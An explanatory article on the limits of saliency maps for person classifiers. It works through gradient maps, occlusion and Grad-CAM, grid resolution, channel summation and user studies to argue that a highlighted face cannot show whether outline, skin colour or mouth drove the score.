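# Why a saliency map over a face cannot show which features a person classifier used

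## What is a saliency map of a person classifier?

A saliency map gives each location in an image one number for its importance to a classifier's score. It usually appears as a heatmap over the original photograph, with warmer colors for higher numbers. A person classifier is a model that outputs a score for whether an image, or a box within it, contains a human being. Engineers make saliency maps of these models because they are neural networks, whose learned numbers people can't easily interpret, and a map at least links the score to places in the image.

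Person classifiers are common. *Wake Vision* (Banbury, Njor and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of almost six million images for training classifiers small enough to run on microcontrollers with a few hundred kilobytes of memory. The uses listed in the paper include sensing whether a room is occupied, controlling heating and lighting, detecting poachers, and switching on a larger, more power-intensive model when somebody comes into view. Each training image is labeled either "person" or "no person". The label does not specify which features identify a person, so the classifier can base its decision on any property that separates the two sets of images.

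For example, a person classifier might give a score of 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a 224 by 224 pixel photograph of one person facing the camera. Its saliency map is warm over the face and cool everywhere else. Saying that the classifier "recognised the face" could mean several things. The score may depend on the outline of the face against the background. It may depend on skin colour, in which case a flat patch of the right colour would score nearly as high. It may also depend on the mouth and lips, or on a mixture of these features, and there is no reason to expect a network to use only one.

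The map is of some use here, because a warm patch over a street sign or a watermark in the corner would have pointed to a different problem. But the patch is on the face, and so are all three candidates, so we can't use the map to tell them apart.

### Regions and features

Much of the trouble in interpreting a saliency map comes from confusing regions with features. A region is a place in the image, such as the area of the mouth. A feature is a visual property that the classifier's score may depend on, such as outline, skin colour or the presence of a mouth. A saliency map has one number per place, so it describes regions rather than the features the classifier might have used.

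The word "mouth" is ambiguous because it can mean a region of the image or a feature. Painting over the lips in matching skin colour removes the feature, the presence of a mouth, but leaves the region.

A classifier uses a feature if changing that feature while keeping the others fixed changes the score for at least one combination of the others. For example, a classifier that ignores the lips on a well-lit face but depends on them on a poorly lit one still uses the lips.

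Saliency maps for different facial features can highlight the same region. *Segment-based Methods for Facial Attribute Detection from Partial Faces* (2018) includes maps for a network that labels attributes of a face from a crop of it. On one crop, the maps highlighted the chin and cheeks for stubble, for a goatee and for sideburns. On other crops, the highlighted area did change with the attribute, appearing near the eyes for bags under the eyes and at the bridge of the nose for glasses. A region can therefore hint at a feature, but in that task each attribute had its own label, which already named the feature. A person classifier has only the label "person", which doesn't name any of the features it might have used.

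*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides the whole field's explanations into those that split an image into places and those that split a prediction into concepts. The three methods below all produce the first kind.

### The gradient of the score

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began from an easy case. If the score were just a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. A real network is not a weighted sum, but very close to any one image it behaves approximately like one, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. The recipe is short:

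1. Run the image through the network and take the raw score $s$, the number that comes before the final squashing into the range 0 to 1. With the usual logistic squashing, an output of 0.95 corresponds to a raw score of about 2.94.
2. Work backwards through the network to obtain the derivative of $s$ with respect to every pixel value. A colour image has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so the example photograph yields 150,528 derivatives.
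3. At each pixel, keep the largest of the three magnitudes.

$$M(i,j)=\max_{c}\left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_{ijc}}\right|$$

Here $x_{ijc}$ is the value of colour $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$. The derivative is the rate at which the score would change under a very small change to that value. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a pixel with a large saliency value as one the network is "looking at", which is less precise than the formula.

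Step 3 also discards colour information that the derivatives contain. Suppose that more red in a cheek pixel would raise the score and more blue would lower it. The map keeps only the size of the larger derivative, without its sign or colour. This loss matters when skin colour is one of the features the classifier may have used.

### Covering part of the image

Occlusion means covering a region and recording how far the score falls. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. As a formula, with $f(x)$ for the score of image $x$ and $u$ for the position of the window:

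$$M(u)=f(x)-f(x\text{ with window }u\text{ covered})$$

If a square over the lower half of the face reduces the score from 0.95 to 0.60, the map's value there is 0.35. If a square over the background leaves the score at 0.95, the map's value there is 0.

Zeiler and Fergus studied general object recognition, and one of their test images shows a Pomeranian with a ball. When a square covered the dog's face but not the ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". This is good evidence that the face region affected the "pomeranian" output. It doesn't show whether the network used fur colour, muzzle shape or the eyes, because the square hides them all together.

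The method needs only the network's scores, not access to its internals. Bau (2024) points out in *Salience Maps* that one image can take hundreds of runs and that some of the choices are arbitrary, since a blur or a circle would be as defensible as a grey square. On the example photograph, a 32-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time has 25 positions in each direction, which makes 625 runs. Smaller steps produce a smoother-looking map, but each number still measures the effect of covering a whole window.

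### Weighting the channels of a late layer

The warm patch in the running case most likely comes from Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) or a related method, since these are the methods that typically produce a single soft blob. They rely on how a convolutional network stores an image. The network slides small learned filters over its input, layer after layer. Each layer has many channels, which are grids of numbers that each respond to some pattern across the image. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) describes a channel of the last layer as a map of where its visual pattern is present.

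Their method, class activation mapping, is the forerunner, and it has a neat property. In the networks they built, the last layer's channels feed the output through a plain average and a set of weights. The score is therefore an exact sum over locations (apart from a constant), and each cell of the map holds that location's share. Most networks have more machinery between the last grid and the output. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the idea to them by using derivatives in place of the weights:

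1. Run the image through the network and take the raw score $s$.
2. For each channel $A^k$ of the chosen layer, find the derivative of $s$ with respect to every cell, and average these over the grid. The average $\alpha_k$ is the channel's weight.
3. Multiply each channel by its weight and add the channels together, cell by cell.
4. Set negative totals to zero.

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad M(i,j)=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

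$Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. Selvaraju and colleagues included step 4 because they wanted only the evidence in favour of the class. After the addition in step 3, a cell's value no longer shows which channels made it high, so quite different classifiers can share a map.

On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlighted patches very similar to those from occlusion, using a small fraction of the computation. It has become a standard tool partly for that reason.

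Before the map is displayed, software rescales its values to run from 0 to 1 and lays them over the photograph, as the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* describes. The hottest spot therefore looks equally hot whether the raw values were large or small. Cai (2025) notes in *Region-CAM* that conventional activation maps pick out only the most discriminative part of an object and often fail to cover the rest. This may fully explain why the face looks warm and the body cool, so a cool torso does not show that the torso was irrelevant.

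### How much of a face fits in one cell

A Grad-CAM map has one independent value for each cell in the layer it comes from. For inputs of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer is typically a grid of 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells, according to *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026). In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the grid is 7 by 7, as shown in the architecture table of *Towards Image Understanding from Deep Compression without Decoding* (2018).

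Dividing 224 pixels by 7 gives cells 32 pixels on a side. If the face in the photograph is 64 pixels wide and 64 high and lines up with the grid, it fills four cells, two across and two down. A reasonable assumed size for the mouth is 26 by 10 pixels, which is small enough to fit inside a single cell.

Where the mouth falls depends on how the face lines up with the cells. If the face exactly covers four cells, its midline runs along a cell border, and a centred mouth has 13 pixels of its width in each of the two lower cells. It fills 130 of the 1,024 pixels in each, about an eighth. If the face is 16 pixels further to one side, the whole mouth falls in one cell but still fills only a quarter of it. The rest of the cell is chin, cheek and perhaps some jawline, and a single number covers the whole cell.

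The saliency map is coarse, meaning that its smallest unit, a cell, is at least as large as a facial part. Cell size varies with the network. The vision transformer ViT-B/16, which processes an image as a grid of square patches, has 14 by 14 cells in the maps shown in *JAFAR* (2025). Each cell is 16 pixels wide, and the face covers sixteen of them, but a cell still has about the same area as the entire mouth.

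The 49-cell grid is not visible in the printed overlay because the software enlarges it to the size of the photograph. *Winsor-CAM* (2025) reports that most Grad-CAM implementations default to bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells smoothly. Repeating each cell's value across its square would leave the blocks visible. In a smooth overlay of the example photograph, each of the 50,176 values is a fixed weighted average of at most four of the original 49. The enlargement adds no information, because anyone with the 49 numbers and the blending rule could redraw the overlay exactly.

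Blending can create a false impression, though. Suppose the four face cells are equally warm and their neighbours are cold. Blending then gives a bright square over the middle 32 pixels of the face, fading outwards, so the map seems to be centred on the nose. That peak comes from the positions of the cell centres, since no cell's value is specific to the nose.

Coarse maps can be poor at locating even whole objects. Zhou and colleagues compared GoogLeNet, an object-recognition network with a 7 by 7 grid, to a version they had altered to have a 14 by 14 grid. The original named objects more accurately (31.9 per cent error against 35.0), but its maps located them less accurately (60.1 per cent error against 56.4), which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the lower resolution. The two networks also differ in other ways, so resolution may not explain the whole difference. Coarseness probably matters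 more for a mouth, which is much smaller than a dog or a car.

John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2021), in *Canonical Saliency Maps*, applied a range of mapping methods to a face-recognition network and found that most of them highlighted a large area in the centre of the face. They argue that when the face is always in the middle of the image, "where in the image" matters less than "where on the face". The running case starts from a wider photograph, so its map did locate the relevant area in the image. However, with 32-pixel cells the map shows little about where on the face that area is, and location alone could not fully settle whether the classifier used outline, colour or lips.

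### Which people the classifier will miss

Each of the three candidate features would lead to different failures. A classifier that relies on skin colour will tend to miss people whose skin colour is rare in its training images, and perhaps anyone under coloured street lighting or in a black-and-white photograph. One that relies on a visible mouth will have trouble with masks, scarves and turned heads. One that relies on outline will have trouble with hoods and half-hidden faces, and may classify a shop mannequin as a person.

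Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in street scenes from European cities. 30.1 per cent of the pedestrians had their backs to the camera, so a detector that needed to see a mouth would miss nearly a third of them. The detectors plainly did not need one, since hiding lower-body joints hurt detection more than hiding the head did. This result can't be assumed to hold for close photographs, because about half of the pedestrians were under 110 pixels tall, which makes their heads at most about 15 pixels high and their mouths two or three.

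Khoshkdahan and colleagues also cite earlier findings that detectors miss children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults, and that precision is 2.8 per cent lower for darker-skinned people in low light. The second gap could arise because the detector relies on skin colour, because it relies on outline and dark skin is harder to distinguish from a dark background, or because the training data included too few dark-skinned people.

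Banbury and colleagues supply test subsets for lighting, distance, perceived age, perceived gender and depictions of people. These subsets show whom a classifier misses but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. More photographs of dark-skinned people might well repair a classifier that has learned too narrow a range of skin colours, but they would do little for one that cannot detect a person wearing a surgical mask.

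## Why can the same highlighted face come from different classifiers?

A grey square over a face removes the outline, the skin colour and the mouth together. The single drop in score doesn't show how much each feature contributed. Grad-CAM doesn't cover anything, but it has the same problem because it adds the channels together.

### Two conditions out of eight

Let $S$, $C$ and $M$ stand for the face's shape, skin colour and mouth. Each is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and the rest of the photograph stays the same. The classifier's score is then some function $g(S,C,M)$ of these features, which have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations.

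Covering the whole face makes use of two of them. The untouched photograph is condition (1,1,1), and the photograph with a square over the face is (0,0,0). The map's value over the face is the difference between the two scores:

$$D=g(1,1,1)-g(0,0,0)$$

Three classifiers could each use a single feature. The first scores 1 whenever the shape is present, so $g=S$. The second has $g=C$, and the third has $g=M$. All three score 1 on the photograph and 0 on the covered version, so $D=1$ for each and their maps are identical. Their scores differ only in the other six conditions, which this test never produces. Painting over the lips in matching skin colour gives (1,1,0), where the third classifier scores 0 and the other two still score 1. A flat patch of skin colour, (0,1,0), scores 1 only with the second classifier.

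Classifiers that combine the two features also have the same map. One classifier might require both the outline and the skin colour, while another accepts either. Both have $D=1$, but the first would miss everybody in a black-and-white photograph, while the second would still find anyone whose outline was clear.

If scores can only be 0 or 1, there are $2^8=256$ possible rules for three features, and fixing the score in two conditions leaves $2^6=64$. By the earlier definition of using a feature, three of those rules use a single feature, six use exactly two, and the other 55 use all three. These counts aren't probabilities, because training doesn't pick rules at random. But 60 of the 64 rules use skin colour and four don't, and the counts are the same for shape and for the mouth, so the map neither establishes nor rules out the use of any of these features.

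Real scores are graded, which makes things worse. Suppose that covering the face takes the running example from 0.95 down to 0.15. The simplest graded rule just adds up a contribution from each feature:

$$g=0.15+aS+bC+cM,\qquad a+b+c=0.80$$

That is one equation with three unknowns. Shape could account for the whole 0.80, or skin colour could, or the split could be 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20. If the features interact, so that the mouth matters only when the outline is poor, even more combinations could produce the same total.

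This account is slightly idealised, because a grey square doesn't fully remove a face. Hair, ears and a collar may still suggest a head, and the square adds edges. The covered photograph may therefore fall somewhere between (0,0,0) and (1,0,0), and the map doesn't show where.

Location does show which feature a classifier used when the rival features lie in different places. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, which appeared only in the wolf pictures. Participants trusted the classifier less after seeing the explanations, as Ribeiro and colleagues had intended.

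When the two candidate features are the animal and the snow, occlusion can produce all four conditions by covering neither, either one, or both. On a face, however, no covering square can remove the skin colour and leave the outline. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, observe that earlier user studies of bias discovery mainly tested saliency maps on datasets with one simple bias, such as a background or a watermark. Good results on those datasets are therefore weak evidence about how well saliency maps work on faces.

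### What the channel sum discards

Grad-CAM never covers any part of the image, so the argument from eight conditions doesn't apply to it directly. Its map still can't show how much each channel contributed, because it adds the channels together in each cell. For example, three channels might respond to a facial outline, skin colour and a mouth. If each has an activation of 1 in a cell over the face, the height of the map there is the sum of the three channel weights.

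| Classifier | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Weight on mouth | Height of the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Colour only | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Mouth only | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Equal mixture | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Weights can also be negative. A classifier with weights of 1.5, −0.6 and 0 has a height of 0.9 as well, although its skin-colour channel counts against "person". Setting negative totals to zero doesn't reveal this, because that step comes after the addition.

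A finished heatmap contains only the sum across channels, although the software has each channel's weight when it draws the map and some methods keep the channels separate.

The table has only three channels. In *Segment-based Methods for Facial Attribute Detection from Partial Faces*, the network for each crop of the face has 256 channels in its last convolutional layer, so every cell of its class activation maps is a sum of 256 products. Real channels also don't have to match one feature each, unlike the three in the table.

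Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) make the same point about a wider family of methods in *Disentangling Hallucinations*. They study vision-language models, which score how well an image matches a piece of text, and write many common mapping methods as weighted combinations of a network's internal maps. They describe each of these methods as reducing a representation with very many dimensions to one number per location.

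The table assumes that the three channels respond in the same cells, but often they won't. A skin-colour channel should also respond to bare hands and arms, so if a classifier used only that channel, its Grad-CAM map should highlight bare hands. Many photographs show no hands, but if hands are visible and not highlighted, that is some evidence against a pure skin-colour rule, though not against a mixture of channels. Occluding the hands wouldn't help much, because the classifier can use the skin on the face instead.

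### Detectors built on different cues

Engineers have built working face detectors on quite different cues, so more than one of the rival rules works in practice. The detector that Viola and Jones published in 2001 compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles in a greyscale image, so it cannot use skin hue. The detector that Hsu and colleagues published in 2002 first picks out skin-coloured areas, then checks them for eyes and a mouth. A highlighted patch over the face would fairly show where either detector found its evidence.

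*HitoMi-Cam* (Ono, 2025) presents a person detector that does not use human shape. Its camera has four filtered lenses, which record each pixel in bands of light centred on 457, 565, 645 and 735 nanometres. Common clothing fibres reflect these bands in characteristic proportions. A tiny network, with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units, labels each pixel "clothing" or "non-clothing" from its four brightness values alone. The software then cleans up the patches of clothing and draws a box around each one.

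Ono compared this device with seven ordinary detectors on three sets of scenes, using average precision. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the targets with fewer false alarms.

| Scenes | HitoMi-Cam | Best ordinary detector |
|---|---|---|
| General scenes, mostly people standing | 0.340 | 0.978 |
| One person making fast, extreme movements | 0.957 | 0.976 |
| Simulated search and rescue | 0.935 | 0.538 |

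The rescue scenes contained no people. Ono laid clothes on the ground in unusual shapes and counted them as targets because clothing may indicate a person. The ordinary detectors often labelled the heaps as something else, such as "dog" or "kite", and Ono takes their poor scores as a sign that they depend on human shape. That is plausible, but a heap of clothes also lacks skin and a face, so the result doesn't show which of these features the detectors depend on. The figures for HitoMi-Cam are probably also somewhat high, because Ono picked the reported model from 42 training runs.

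HitoMi-Cam shows that a "person" output can be useful, at least in some conditions, without any information about outline, skin or mouth. Its saliency map would highlight the clothes rather than the face, so it is not one of the classifiers that could have produced the highlighted face in the running example.

In all of these detectors a designer chose the cue, but a network can also learn several overlapping cues on its own during training. Sixt and colleagues measured a case of this using generated pictures of two imaginary animals, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", each made of eight blocks. The animals differ mainly in whether one pair of legs sits inwards or outwards. The researchers also linked the animal's colour and the roundness of its blocks to the class, but more loosely. They trained a network to tell the animals apart, which it did with 96.7 per cent accuracy.

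Because a computer draws the pictures, Sixt and colleagues could change one property at a time and see whether the network's classification flipped. Moving the legs flipped it in 41.7 per cent of cases, changing the colour in 7.1 per cent and changing the shape of the blocks in 3.9 per cent. Changing the background flipped it in 2.6 per cent, even though the background had no connection with the class.

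The direction of the score changes separates block shape from background better than the flips alone, which make shape look hardly more important. Sixt and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the size of each alteration to the resulting change in the raw score. The line accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in the score for colour, 31 per cent for block shape, and less than 1 per cent for background. So the network responded consistently to both the colour and the shape of the same body, though not equally, while altering the background moved the score slightly up or down at random.

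Sixt and colleagues deliberately put colour and shape in the same place, because overlapping properties directly challenge saliency maps. They mention faces as a real example, since the visual signs of race and gender occupy the same parts of a face.

### Near-identical maps for different outputs

Some published saliency maps look alike even though the outputs they explain have different meanings. *Visualizing and Quantifying Discriminative Features for Face Recognition*, by Castañón and Byrne, uses a network trained on 2.6 million images to recognize 2,622 celebrities. The paper's main mapping method, excitation backprop, starts from one output and passes credit backwards through the network's positive connections to the pixels.

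Castañón and Byrne drew saliency maps for Sam Waterston, Judd Hirsch and Taylor Swift, each on that person's own photograph. The three maps are nearly the same, with the eyes and nose highlighted more strongly than the cheeks and mouth. They also compared the maps for "Jared Leto" and "not Jared Leto" on a single photograph, and report that a human observer cannot tell these two maps apart.

A further test suggests that such maps do carry information. Castañón and Byrne hid the pixels of each image in order, starting with those the map ranked least important. With 70 per cent of the pixels hidden, the network still named the right person more than 80 per cent of the time, far more often than when they hid pixels at random. So the maps correctly located the useful information, but they didn't show what distinguished one celebrity from another.

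Subtracting one map from another did bring out small differences. Swift's lips counted for slightly more than other people's, as did Waterston's eyebrows and Hirsch's nose. This is an improvement, though the subtraction was sometimes unstable, and Castañón and Byrne had to modify it. The result still shows only a region, so a difference at the lips could come from their colour, their outline or their contrast with the surrounding skin.

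Maps for different facial attributes can also highlight the same region. Those for stubble, a goatee and sideburns share the chin and cheeks. In *Segment-based Methods for Facial Attribute Detection from Partial Faces*, a network given the upper right part of the face produced maps for "bald", "receding hairline" and "wearing hat" that all highlighted the same top corner of the head. A bald scalp and a hat don't look much alike, so the network can hardly have relied on the same visual property for both.

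The lower-face network seems to have learned something about goatees, so a lack of learning doesn't seem to explain why the outputs agree in that case. On the standard test photographs, a procedure that relies on this network whenever the lower face is visible was correct 96.7 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 per cent for guessing from how common goatees are. The gain is only three percentage points, but it nearly halves the number of errors.

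In each of these cases, the outputs belong to one network, so they share the same channels and differ only in how they weight them, as in the table of weights above. Two person classifiers trained separately would differ in their channels too, and their maps might differ more. The published cases show that maps for different decisions can match, but not how often this happens between separate classifiers.

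Maps for different labels sometimes mark different parts of an image. *When saliency goes off on a tangent* (2021) compares several methods on object-recognition photographs for which the network had two leading answers, such as "hummingbird" and "whistle", or "English springer" and "border collie". Of the methods tested, which included occlusion and SmoothGrad (which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image), only Grad-CAM marked separate parts of the image for the two answers. This is an advantage, but Grad-CAM separated the answers by assigning them to different places, and three features of one face don't occupy different places.

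Bilgiç and colleagues measured the resemblance on a larger scale. For each of 4,276 photographs in which people had traced the outline of an object, they made one map for the right word and one for a wrong word, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They scored how well each map overlapped the real object, with 100 as a perfect match. For Grad-CAM on CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, the right word scored 44.7 and the wrong word 33.8. For another method, CheferCAM, on a similar model called SigLIP, the scores were 37.7 and 36.7, so the map for the wrong word matched the object almost as well as the map for the right one.

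Their explanation is geometrical. These models represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector, and related words have vectors that point partly in the same direction. Write $a_A$ for the vector of the word for the object in the picture, $a_B$ for the vector of the wrong word, and $\theta$ for the angle between them. With both vectors scaled to length 1, the wrong word splits into a part shared with the right word and a remainder $r$ at right angles to it:

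$$a_B=\cos\theta\;a_A+r$$

For the simplest methods the map depends linearly on the word's vector. This means that adding vectors adds their maps and multiplying a vector by a number multiplies its map by the same number. Writing $V$ for the maps gives

$$V_B=\cos\theta\;V_A+V_r$$

So the wrong word's map contains a weaker copy of the right word's map. The average value of $\cos\theta$ was 0.59 across all 499,500 pairs of labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of object photographs. At that value, the copy has 59 per cent of the original's strength, and if the rest of the wrong word's map adds little, rescaling the map for display restores the copy to full brightness.

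The linear step is only approximate for some of the methods. Word similarity also correlated only modestly with false highlighting, from 0.18 to 0.35 depending on the method, so shared directions explain only part of the false highlighting. A person classifier has a single output and no words to compare, but when two decisions share a component, their maps still share it too.

### What people read into a highlighted region

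A map that fits many rules would do little harm if its readers kept all of them in mind. To study what readers conclude, Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to work out how a network recognised cats and horses. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works back from the network's score and divides it among the pixels. This method tends to trace the contours of objects, so the maps were finer than the broad regions Grad-CAM highlights.

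Each participant worked through 14 images, seven for each animal. Each image appeared with 12 similar examples and the network's results for them: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for the examples and, independently, half saw the network's scores, which made four groups. Nobody saw a map for the image being tested. Participants had to list two or three features they thought the network was sensitive to, and then predict whether it would detect the animal.

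Participants predicted correctly 60.7 per cent of the time with maps and 55.1 per cent without. Over 14 images, that is less than one extra correct answer, and the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Showing the scores made no significant difference, and the maps did not make participants more confident. Participants did worst on the images that the network got wrong, predicting fewer than half correctly.

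The maps had a much larger effect on the features people named. Alqaraawi and colleagues sorted these into features that a map could highlight, such as ears, legs, fur or outline, and general properties such as colour, background and image quality. Features of the first kind made up 83.9 per cent of those named by people who saw maps and 54.6 per cent of those named by people who did not. For the horse images, people who saw no maps mentioned colour more often, but Alqaraawi and colleagues did not test colour separately.

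For the person classifier, this suggests that someone shown a highlighted face would be more likely to name the mouth or the outline and less likely to name skin colour. The evidence is limited, since the study covered only two animals, one network and one kind of map. More importantly, nobody had established whether the network used colour, so naming colour less often may have been a mistake or a correct inference. Alqaraawi and colleagues raise the possibility that maps draw readers' attention away from properties that no group of pixels can represent.

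Bilgiç and colleagues ran a study in which they knew which word had produced each heatmap, but the participants did not. They showed 200 people from 21 countries heatmaps for 50 photographs, each containing at least two different objects. Participants chose which class they thought the model was focusing on, from two objects in the photograph and "None of them", and then rated their confidence.

People's accuracy depended heavily on which of five mapping methods produced the map, and on whether Bilgiç and colleagues had first removed the part of the word's vector that it shared with related words. Both effects were far too large to be due to chance, and removing the shared part made people more accurate and more confident. But this question was easier than the one about the face, because the two objects were in different places. A good map could in principle show the answer, and nobody had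 to choose between an object's colour and its shape.

Sixt and colleagues used imaginary animals, which come closest to the problem of the face because their colour and shape overlap and the true importance of each is known. They recruited 240 people for their main study and kept the answers of 192. Each participant saw one of three displays and judged whether each of five properties was relevant to the network.

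The first display was a plain grid of example pictures, sorted by the network's score. The second showed counterfactuals, which are versions of a picture altered step by step to raise or lower the score. The third highlighted the regions where certain patterns inside the network were active. It is relevant here because, like a saliency map, it marks places on a coarse grid, in this case 8 by 8 cells. However, it is not a saliency map of the score, and the patterns it marked correlated only modestly with the score.

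| Share of correct judgements (%) | Highlighted regions | Sorted examples | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal's colour | 32.2 | 59.2 | 82.3 |
| Shape of the blocks | 32.2 | 93.0 | 90.3 |
| Background | 18.6 | 95.8 | 79.0 |
| All five properties | 32.2 | 80.8 | 84.5 |

People shown the highlighted regions scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Their written reasons show where they got stuck. One participant had expected only the legs to be highlighted if the legs mattered, but found the whole animal highlighted in every image. Another noticed that the highlight fell on the animal and not on the background, and concluded that "it could be because of color, shape or rotation". This participant had read the display correctly, but could not tell from it which of those features mattered.

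The highlights don't fully explain the low score on colour, because participants also had trouble spotting colour in the sorted examples. In a preliminary study by Sixt and colleagues, 49 per cent of participants judged colour correctly from the examples alone. In an earlier study with 30 participants, reported in *Two4Two* (2021), 43 per cent noticed that colour mattered, while 83 per cent confirmed the position of the limbs. Participants in several groups assumed that a relevant colour would have to appear in every picture of one class, so some ruled colour out after seeing a single blue Stretchy.

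Counterfactuals raised the figure for colour to 82.3 per cent, since people could watch the colour change along with the score. But the altered pictures also changed the background's colour very slightly, by about a tenth as much as the animal's, and 12 of the 21 participants who mentioned noticing this wrongly took it as a sign that the background was relevant.

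## Would a sharper or more faithful map settle it?

Making a saliency map sharper or more faithful is worthwhile, but neither change can separate features that lie in the same place. A sharper map has smaller cells, and a more faithful map has numbers that match what the network responds to. People usually ask for such improvements when a warm patch is vague.

### Ambiguity of place and of property

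One cell of a coarse map covers the mouth and some of the chin and cheek, so a reader can't tell which of them the classifier used. A reader also can't tell which property it used, because the outline, shading and colour of a cheek lie in the same pixels. Smaller cells can separate the mouth from the cheek, but not the cheek's colour from its shading.

Cropping the example photograph to the face and enlarging the crop to the full 224 by 224 pixels makes the 64-pixel-wide face 3.5 times larger. The mouth grows from 26 by 10 pixels to 91 by 35. The Grad-CAM grid still has 7 by 7 cells, each 32 pixels wide, so the mouth now covers about three cells by one. A classifier that depends on the mouth could now produce a warm bar low on the face, while one that depends on the cheeks could leave that area cool.

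The crop is a different input, without the body or most of the background, so the classifier may respond to different things in it. Each cell's number also depends on more of the image than its own 32-pixel square, because each layer of filters draws on neighbouring cells of the layer before.

Occlusion can work on the original photograph with a smaller window. As John and colleagues point out, the size of the window and the step between positions set the map's resolution. A 10-pixel square that moves 2 pixels at a time has 108 positions in each direction, which takes 11,664 runs instead of 625. But such a small square may hide too little to change the score. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, note that occlusion works poorly for small features, large features and sets of features.

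A sharper map still cannot separate the features within the cheek, because even a single pixel contributes to several of them. A pixel with a red value of 200, a green value of 150 and a blue value of 130 has both a brightness and a hue, and its differences from neighbouring pixels contribute to the shading and, at the jaw, the outline. Replacing 49 cells with 50,176 pixels gives the map 1,024 times as many locations, but each location still has only one number for all of these features.

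A very fine map may give some evidence about whether the classifier used the face's outline. A thin warm line along the jaw, with cool cheeks, would suggest that the classifier doesn't respond to just any flat patch of skin colour. But the jaw is visible only because the skin differs from the background in brightness or colour, so the line could also come from a classifier that responds to the border of a skin-coloured area. Warm cheeks wouldn't rule out shape, since shading conveys the roundness of a face.

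### Separate maps for brightness and colour

Gradient maps already have one value per pixel. On a face-recognition network, John and colleagues found these maps scattered and hard to interpret. Guided backpropagation, a variant that passes only positive signals back through the network, showed finer facial detail but wasn't sensitive to the class it was supposed to explain, so that detail may reflect the photograph more than the network's decision.

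Separating brightness from colour helps more. Suppose two classifiers each compute a raw score by adding up contributions from the cheek pixels. One responds only to brightness and the other only to redness. The table gives the derivatives of each score at one cheek pixel. "Brighter" means adding the same small amount to all three colours. "Redder" means adding that amount to red and subtracting half of it from both green and blue, which leaves the total unchanged.

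| Classifier | Red | Green | Blue | Largest magnitude | Effect of brighter | Effect of redder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness only | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Redness only | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.15 |

The standard gradient map keeps only the largest of the three magnitudes, so it is identical for the two classifiers. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) adds up the three magnitudes instead. The sums are 0.30 and 0.20, but if every cheek pixel behaves alike, rescaling the map for display removes the difference. Separate maps for brightness and redness do distinguish these classifiers.

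The pair works because it gives more than one number per location. But the brightness map still combines skin lightness, shading, outline and the dark line between the lips, and the colour map combines skin hue with lip colour. Derivatives also describe only the effects of very small changes. A classifier might hardly respond to a slightly greyer cheek and still miss the same person in a black-and-white photograph.

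### Signed maps

A signed map keeps the direction of each effect. Suppose the face is lighter than the wall behind it, and brightening the cheek raises the score. The classifier may favour light skin, or it may respond to the contrast between face and wall. The map's values on the cheek can't distinguish these explanations, but its values on the wall beside the face might. Those should be negative if the classifier responds to contrast, since brightening the wall reduces it, and near zero if the classifier only favours light skin.

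So the signs of the gradient values can give some evidence about outline in a simple case. Real gradient maps are scattered, though, so the pattern may be hard to see. Even a clear band of negative values would be consistent with a classifier that uses both contrast and light skin.

### Maps on a standard face

John and colleagues transfer the map from the photograph to a standard face. They fit a three-dimensional face model to the photograph, which matches points on it to points on a neutral frontal face. They then cover each point in the photograph with a small patch and plot the result at the matching place, averaging the results where patches overlap. Without this averaging, the nose looked unimportant, mainly because the face model has few points there.

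Averaging over many photographs gives one map for the whole network. The pattern was obvious after 100 images and practically unchanged after 1,000, so it is unlikely to come from an accident of one photograph. However, an average can hide the fact that a classifier relies on the lips in some photographs and on the jaw in others.

John and colleagues report that their maps helped them discover that gender classifiers rely on eye make-up, a bias they attribute to training on celebrity faces. The maps can show only the location, in this case the area around the eyes. Eyelashes, eyebrows and eye shadow are all in that area, so identifying make-up as the cause takes further evidence.

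### Person rather than what?

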